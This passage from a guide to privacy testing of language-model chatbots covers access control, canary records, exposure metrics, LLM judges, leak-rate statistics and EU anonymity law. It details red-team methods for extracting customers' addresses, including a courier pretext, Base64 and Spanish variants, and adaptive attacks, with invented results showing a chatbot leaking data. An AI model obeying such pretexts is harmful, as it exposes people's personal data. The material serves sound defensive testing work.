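The gateway is not yet a practical replacement. Open models small enough for an ordinary computer could not apply the rules reliably, so Grötzner and Tippe used Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself an outside service, in place of a future local model. The model also only estimates how many people fit a description, and nobody tested whether the writers could be identified from the rewritten messages. The gateway is designed to hide people's identities, so it may leave an illness in the text if the model predicts that the reader cannot connect it to a person.

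### Deciding before the model reads

An operator can avoid relying on the model's judgement by controlling what enters the window. Let D be the whole collection of documents and u the person who has logged in. The retrieval software searches only

D(u) = {d ∈ D : u may read d}.

Ordinary software checks u's identity and permissions, so the model never receives documents that u isn't allowed to read. Membership inference also fails for those documents if the search ignores them, because the answer is then the same whether or not they are in the collection.

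Filtering by the person who asks is not enough if the answer goes to somebody else. The human resources employee was entitled to read the background check, but the hiring manager was not. If A is the set of everyone who will see the answer, including the person who asks, the software should search only the documents that all of them may read:

D(A) = ⋂ D(a) for all a in A.

*Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a boundary of this kind for agents' memories, designed to work with any model. But the operator has to know the recipients in advance. In EchoLeak, the employee asked for something for his own use, and the outsider became a recipient only when Copilot sent the outgoing request. The software therefore has to check the destination again before sending anything.

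Permissions also apply to whole documents, but a single document often mixes information that is appropriate to share with information that isn't. Kate may read the transcript's remarks about funding but not the ones about her health. Guo and colleagues built this difficulty into their tasks by placing each protected item beside information that the agent needed. An operator can reduce the problem by storing the two kinds of information separately, so that a chatbot asked about a delivery receives the order's status without the address. Somebody has to separate the text of a transcript or a long email first, and if a model does it, the operator again depends on the model's judgement.

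Access control cannot prevent inference from text that the attacker is already allowed to read. The Reddit users had published their comments, so an attacker needed no permission to read them. Providers' refusals are not a reliable defence either. When Staab and colleagues tested models in 2023, no provider's models refused more than 10.7 per cent of requests to infer personal data on average, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't need a provider.

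## How to test whether a model discloses personal data

Reading the system prompt will not tell the shop how often its chatbot gives away an address. Somebody has to ask for addresses many times, for many different reasons, and count the leaks. Such a test has seven steps:

1. State who the attacker is, what he knows and what he can do.
2. Choose the source under test: the training data, the context or the model's inferences.
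3. Plant invented records in that source.
4. Write requests that vary the pretext and, separately, the wording, language and encoding.
5. Fix the number of attempts before starting.
6. Score the answers.
7. Repeat the test after every change of model or prompt.

### The attacker and the planted records

A leak rate means little unless the tester describes the attacker. A stranger who sends one message to a public chat window is a weaker attacker than a customer who has an account, a neighbour's full name and time for a hundred conversations. The tester should write down what the attacker knows about the target, what the attacker is entitled to see, how many attempts are allowed and whether the attacker can revise a message after a refusal.

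Disclosure also depends on how much of the model's output the attacker can see. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) compares several commercial interfaces and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude returned only text, while Google's Gemini also returned the probabilities of up to 20 likely tokens at each step. An attacker who sees these probabilities can tell when the right digit was almost as likely as the one returned.

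Testers call the planted records canaries. To test whether the model discloses data from its context, the tester puts canaries in the customer database, the mailbox or the document collection. To test whether it discloses training data, somebody has to add canaries to that data before training. The shop cannot do this for a model that another company has already trained, but it can add canaries to its own documents before fine-tuning the model on them.

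To test whether a model can infer personal data, a tester can invent a writer with an age and a home town, then write comments that only hint at both. The tester knows the right answers, whereas the researchers who studied Reddit comments had to guess them. But invented hints may be easier to interpret than those in real comments.

A canary should look like a real record but be impossible to guess. If an invented customer called Jonas Falk has the address jonas.falk@example.com, a model can produce it from his name alone. A random string in front of the @ sign prevents this. The tester should also plant different details in each document, so that a leaked telephone number can be traced to the document it came from.

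### Why fixed lists mostly test form

Many testers start with a published list of attack strings. Each string is one pretext in one wording, so a refusal shows only that the model resists that wording. The developers may have trained the model on the same list, or a filter may contain the list's stock phrases. Many entries also differ only in their encoding or layout, so a list of 500 strings may contain only a handful of different reasons for disclosing personal data. Those reasons are unlikely to include an everyday pretext such as needing someone's address because a parcel label got wet.

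Larger test collections have a similar gap. Iyer and colleagues sorted attacks into a grid of 24 cells by target and technique, and found that three well-known benchmarks together covered at most six. The benchmarks were HarmBench, which tests for harmful answers, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test the theft of information, but only through instructions hidden in outside data. The researchers' taxonomy contains 35 types of attack for stealing information. Eight of these rely on persuasion or deception, as the courier's attack does, and none of the three benchmarks tests them. The counts are approximate because a language model did most of the sorting.

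Two free tools automate much of the work. Nvidia's garak scans a model by sending it prepared prompts and running detectors on the answers. The prompts include known jailbreaks, encoded requests and passages from published texts that the model might complete from memory. Garak is quick to run and good at finding old weaknesses, but most of its prompts are fixed. Microsoft's PyRIT is more of a toolkit. The tester supplies a goal, and PyRIT can translate, encode or rephrase the request, use a second model to carry on the conversation over several turns, and score the result. It therefore suits a test that varies pretext and form separately. Neither tool includes rules about who may see which customer's address, so the tester still has to supply those, along with the records and the pretexts.

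OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first and the disclosure of sensitive information second, and gives typical causes and countermeasures for each risk. An operator can use the list to plan which risks to test for, but it does not specify how many attempts a test should include or what leak rate is acceptable.

### Canaries and exposure in training data

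A developer could test for memorisation by counting how often the model produces a canary. The count is often zero, even when the model has learned a good deal about the secret. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a more sensitive measure called exposure. For a six-digit secret, it works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a sentence with a gap, such as "the access code is" followed by six digits.
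2. He picks one of the 1,000,000 possible codes at random and adds the completed sentence to the training data.
3. He trains the model with the same settings as the final version.
4. He computes the probability that the model gives to each possible code in that sentence, and ranks the codes from most to least probable.

The exposure of the canary is then

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary).

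A canary that ranks first has an exposure of log₂ 1,000,000 − log₂ 1 ≈ 19.9 bits, the highest possible value for six digits. One that ranks 1,000th has an exposure of about 10 bits, and one in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying the codes in the order the model ranks them.

A model may not produce a secret even when the secret's exposure is high. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on financial news and the sentence "The random number is 281265017". The number ranked first among a billion candidates and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But the model's most probable first digit was 0, so an attacker who always took the most probable digit would have missed the number. He could have found it with a better search or by knowing how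 it began.

A long secret has too many possible values to rank them all. In *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, Jagielski (2023) describes the usual shortcut, which is to rank the canary among reference secrets that were generated in the same random way but kept out of the training data. He also calculates that if the model has learned nothing about the canaries, their median exposure is 1, the average is about 1.44, and a quarter of them have an exposure of 2 or more. One in eight would reach 3 by chance, so a single exposure of 3 is weak evidence of memorization.

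Jagielski also shows how canaries can check a claim of differential privacy, the guarantee that limits the influence of each training record by a number ε. Approximately,

ε > ln 2 × (median exposure − 1).

Suppose a developer claims that ε is 1, but canaries that each occur once in the training data have a median exposure of 5. The formula gives a lower limit of about 2.8 for ε. Unless sampling error explains the gap, the claim is wrong or the training software has a fault. If each canary occurs ten times, the developer has to divide the limit by ten.

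Google used exposure to test Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the messages of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues inserted canaries, sequences of five or seven random words, between 1 and 10,000 times into about a billion training sequences. The model showed no sign of memorising the rarest canaries. Those inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, which puts them in the top thousandth of candidates but leaves them too improbable to extract. This result applies only to that training set-up. In another experiment, two models trained with different settings had almost the same accuracy, but one memorised a canary so strongly that nine copies in the training data were enough for the researchers to extract it.

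Recent work makes canary results harder to generalise. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained open models to turn rough emails into formal ones that ended with a four-digit code belonging to the sender. When the rough draft also contained the code, the model learned to copy it and could fail to recall it from an email without the code, even after many repetitions. When the code was blacked out in the draft, the model had to predict it from the rest of the email and could learn to recall it reliably. A company that blacks out addresses in its customers' messages but overlooks them in its staff's replies would therefore create the more dangerous kind of training data.

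A canary's exposure also depends on the other canaries in the data. In one model, canaries that occurred twice had clearly raised exposure when the data also contained canaries with up to 64 copies, but exposure was no higher than chance when every canary occurred only twice. Position also had an effect, and a canary with few copies near the end of training could show more memorisation than one with many copies earlier on. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another, trying different positions and sets of canaries, and reporting both the secret's exposure and how often the model produces it. They studied only fine-tuning, so the size of these effects in the first stage of training is unknown.

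### Scoring the answers

For a planted record, an exact match is the best evidence of a leak. A program decodes any encoded text in the answer, removes spaces, converts number words to digits, and then searches for the record's telephone number or street address. When the test involves an agent, the program must also search the emails the agent sends, the web addresses it opens and the requests it makes to tools.

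Exact matching misses paraphrases and fragments. An answer that says somebody lives in "the last house before the ferry" may contain no words from the stored address. Software can accept near matches, for example by counting shared sequences of words. This works well for long passages but badly for personal data, since an address with one wrong digit counts as a near match but identifies a different house.

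Testers often use a second language model as a judge. They give it the true record and the chatbot's answer, and ask whether a reader could learn anything protected from the answer. It is safer not to show the judge the attacker's message, because a story that persuaded the chatbot may also persuade the judge that the disclosure was proper. The judge doesn't need the message, since the tester has already decided who may see which data.

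The judge also makes mistakes, which the tester can measure on a few hundred answers that people have labelled. If the judge flags a share d of the real leaks and a share f of the harmless answers, the true leak rate is approximately

(share of answers flagged − f) / (d − f).

Suppose the judge flags 90 per cent of leaks and 2 per cent of harmless answers. If it flags 5 per cent of all answers in the test, the estimated leak rate is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 3.4 per cent. False alarms matter most when leaks are rare. If 50 of 10,000 answers were leaks, the same judge would flag 45 leaks and 199 harmless answers, so fewer than one in five flagged answers would be a leak. A person should check every flagged answer, and a random sample of the others to find leaks the judge missed.

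Some correct answers are lucky guesses. To measure how many, the tester invents a control set of people with the same kinds of details, keeps them out of the system, and asks the model about them in the same way. If the model names the right home town for 9 per cent of the people in the data and 8 per cent of the controls, it is mostly guessing large towns. The controls need the same mixture of names, towns and formats as the planted records, or the comparison will be misleading.

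A model can still do harm by guessing personal data that it didn't learn in training. In Liu and colleagues' terms, p₀ is the probability that a model produces a text without having learned it from the data, and p₁ is the probability after training on it. Differential privacy and membership tests concern the gap between p₀ and p₁, but an attacker who wants the text cares only about p₁. Training that raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.33 changes little, yet the attacker succeeds in about a third of his attempts. An increase from one in a trillion to one in a billion is a thousandfold, but he will probably never see the text. Testers therefore need the gap to find out where a leak came from, and p₁ to find out how often it happens.

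### An example with 200 invented customers

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop copies its chatbot into a test system with a database of 200 fictitious customers. The attacker is logged in as one of them, Marta Lind, who may see her own record but not the other 199. He knows another customer's full name and can send one message per conversation. Each message asks for the home address of a customer the tester has drawn at random from the 199.

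The tester writes four pretexts in four forms and sends each combination 50 times. The table shows the number of leaks:

| Pretext | Original English | Reworded | Spanish | Base64 | All forms (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 (2.5%) |
| Courier with a ruined label | 14 | 12 | 13 | 5 | 44 (22%) |
| Worried relative | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 (5%) |
| Shop employee checking a refund | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 21 (10.5%) |
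| All pretexts (of 200) | 23 (11.5%) | 21 (10.5%) | 23 (11.5%) | 13 (6.5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The courier's story works almost equally well in the original wording, reworded and in Spanish, so it is a semantic attack by the two-step test for form and meaning. Filtering for its phrases would do little to stop it. The story works less often in Base64, perhaps because the chatbot sometimes fails to decode the message. The bare request, by contrast, produces no leaks in plain English and four in Base64. The encoding may be a syntactic exploit, but a difference of four could also be chance, so the tester should repeat the bare request in both forms with more attempts.

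The overall rate of 10 per cent applies only to this mix of requests. It would have been higher if the tester had written more stories about couriers, and a fixed list of bare requests in English would have produced no leaks.

Exact matching found 71 of the 80 leaks. The judge flagged another 15 answers, and a person confirmed that nine of them were leaks, including one that spelled out the house number in Spanish. The tester then read 100 of the remaining 714 answers and found no leaks. Those 714 answers could still contain about 20 leaks, as explained below.

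The test should also check that customers can still get their own data, because a chatbot that refused everybody would otherwise look perfect. Marta asked for her own address 50 times and received it 49 times. The tester also sent the same 800 requests about invented people who were not in the database. The chatbot never gave a correct address for them, so the 80 leaks were not guesses. However, it often replied that no such customer existed, which it never said about the other 199 customers. An attacker could use this difference to find out who shops there (membership inference). Giving the same refusal in both cases would fix this.

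### What a test without leaks proves

The shop now adds a rule to the system prompt that forbids giving addresses to couriers. The tester sends the courier's story another 300 times and finds no leaks. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of a leak, the probability of finding none in n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the leak rate is about 1 per cent, the probability of seeing no leak in 300 attempts is 5 per cent. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. For n attempts without a leak, this upper limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 such attempts. The same calculation limits what the tester could conclude about the 714 from the 100 unflagged answers.

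A rate of 1 per cent is a real risk when an attacker can try again. His chance of at least one leak in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63 per cent. This is why a tester should report both the rate per attempt and the ASR@k, the share of targets for whom at least one of k attempts succeeds.

These formulas fail when attempts are not independent. If the chatbot's settings remove nearly all randomness, or its software stores and reuses answers, sending one message 300 times is little better than sending it once. Attempts within one conversation also affect each other, and so do separate conversations if the assistant keeps memories. Even with randomness switched on, messages with the same wording tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians estimate the number of independent attempts that such a test is worth as

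n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of attempts per wording and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. Suppose the 300 attempts used ten wordings 30 times each, and ρ is 0.2. They are then worth only about 44 independent attempts, and the upper limit rises from 1 to about 6.6 per cent. A test without leaks cannot reveal ρ, so the tester has to take it from earlier tests or use many more wordings.

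A real attacker also learns from refusals. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Meta-SecAlign stopped nearly all fixed attacks but usually failed when an attacker could keep revising the message. The upper limit of 1 per cent therefore applies only to the kinds of message the tester sent, and part of the budget should go to a human or automated attacker who adapts.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities can compute how likely it is to produce a secret from its training data, even if the chance is one in a million, which 300 attempts would almost never reveal. Liu and colleagues build on this idea. They call a service (l, b)-inextractable if any attacker with only query access needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain any protected stretch of l tokens. For b = 20, that is about a million queries. They estimate the risk from the rank of each correct token, using a method meant to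 cover repeated attempts, different openings and any setting for randomness. The method does not cover addresses in the shop's database.

The shop should repeat the whole test after any change to the model, the system prompt, the search software or the tools. The tester should record the exact model version, because the provider may replace a model without changing its name. He should also keep some pretexts secret from the developers, who could otherwise write a rule for each one without making the chatbot any safer. The new rule about couriers, for example, may do nothing against somebody who claims to be a plumber. Each round also needs new canaries, since the provider may have trained a later model on the earlier conversations.

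### When a model counts as anonymous

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so developers have a strong reason to claim that their models contain no personal data. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, whether this is always true of a model trained on personal data. The board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it is not, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into the training:

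- the likelihood that somebody can extract that person's data directly from the model;
- the likelihood that somebody will obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify somebody. They must weigh the cost, the time, the available technology and other information that could help. They may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one that anybody can download.

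This standard protects each person, so a low average leak rate is not enough if one woman's telephone number comes out every time. It also covers direct access to the model, and a filter on the answers doesn't stop somebody who has the weights. The EDPB says that passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. It wants developers to document who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority cannot confirm that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has not met the legal duty to demonstrate compliance. The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", so no count of clean attempts is enough by itself.

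The standard concerns people whose data was used to train the model. The shop's customer records are in its database, and they remain personal data whatever the status of the model that reads them.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published in draft in July 2026, update the 2014 criteria on which the opinion relied. The draft is open for comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Data is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record in it, link it to other data about that person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about them. If data fails one criterion, further analysis is needed to decide whether it is anonymous. The board expressly mentions that someone might draw such an inference about a person by prompting an AI model.

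An inference is meaningful in this sense if it can affect the person's rights and interests and depends on their data rather than on general knowledge. To check the second condition, the EDPB suggests that the developer produce one version of the model from the full data and another without that person's records. If the inference works equally well with both, it came from facts about the population. The control set follows the same logic. Retraining a large model for each person would be far too expensive, but a developer can get similar evidence by including some canaries in the training data and leaving out others.

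Under the draft, a lucky guess does not count as an inference if nothing shows that it is correct. In one of its examples, somebody uses a data set to estimate the salaries of a large organisation's employees and gets one right, but cannot tell which. If the attacker could recognise the correct estimate, success against that one employee would be enough. A tester should therefore record whether an attacker could tell the true addresses from the false ones, for example because the model repeats the true ones every time.

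### Testing with real people's data

Invented records avoid most of the ethical problems because leaking them harms nobody. However, an invented name and address may belong to a real person, so the tester should check that the address does not exist and use telephone numbers set aside for fiction. The tester should also work on a copy of the system where possible, because a fictitious order in the live database could send a courier to a stranger's door.

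Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that it is uncertain how far the recovery of canaries predicts the recovery of other training records. A developer who wants to know whether a model has memorised real customers' details may therefore have to search its answers for them. That search is itself a use of personal data, as the EDPB says of anonymisation, which needs a legal basis even though it is meant to protect people. Developers who rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis must also show that they could not reasonably achieve the purpose in a less intrusive way, and a test with canaries will often be one.

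If a test needs real records, the people who already have access to them should run it, using as few as the question requires. They can compare the model's answers with the records inside the same protected system and keep only the counts and the type of each leak. Sending the answers to an outside model for judging would disclose the data again. Searching the web to check whether a telephone number is real gives the number to the search company, and calling it disturbs the person the test is meant to protect.

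An outside tester should ask the operator first, because permission to use a chatbot does not include permission to attack it. The tester should also avoid contacting human support staff unless the agreed test includes them. If a real person's details appear unexpectedly, the tester should stop after collecting enough evidence to show the fault, report it privately and give the operator time to fix it. A demonstration can use the tester's own details or a volunteer's, because each can consent to the risk only for themselves, not for the other customers in the database.
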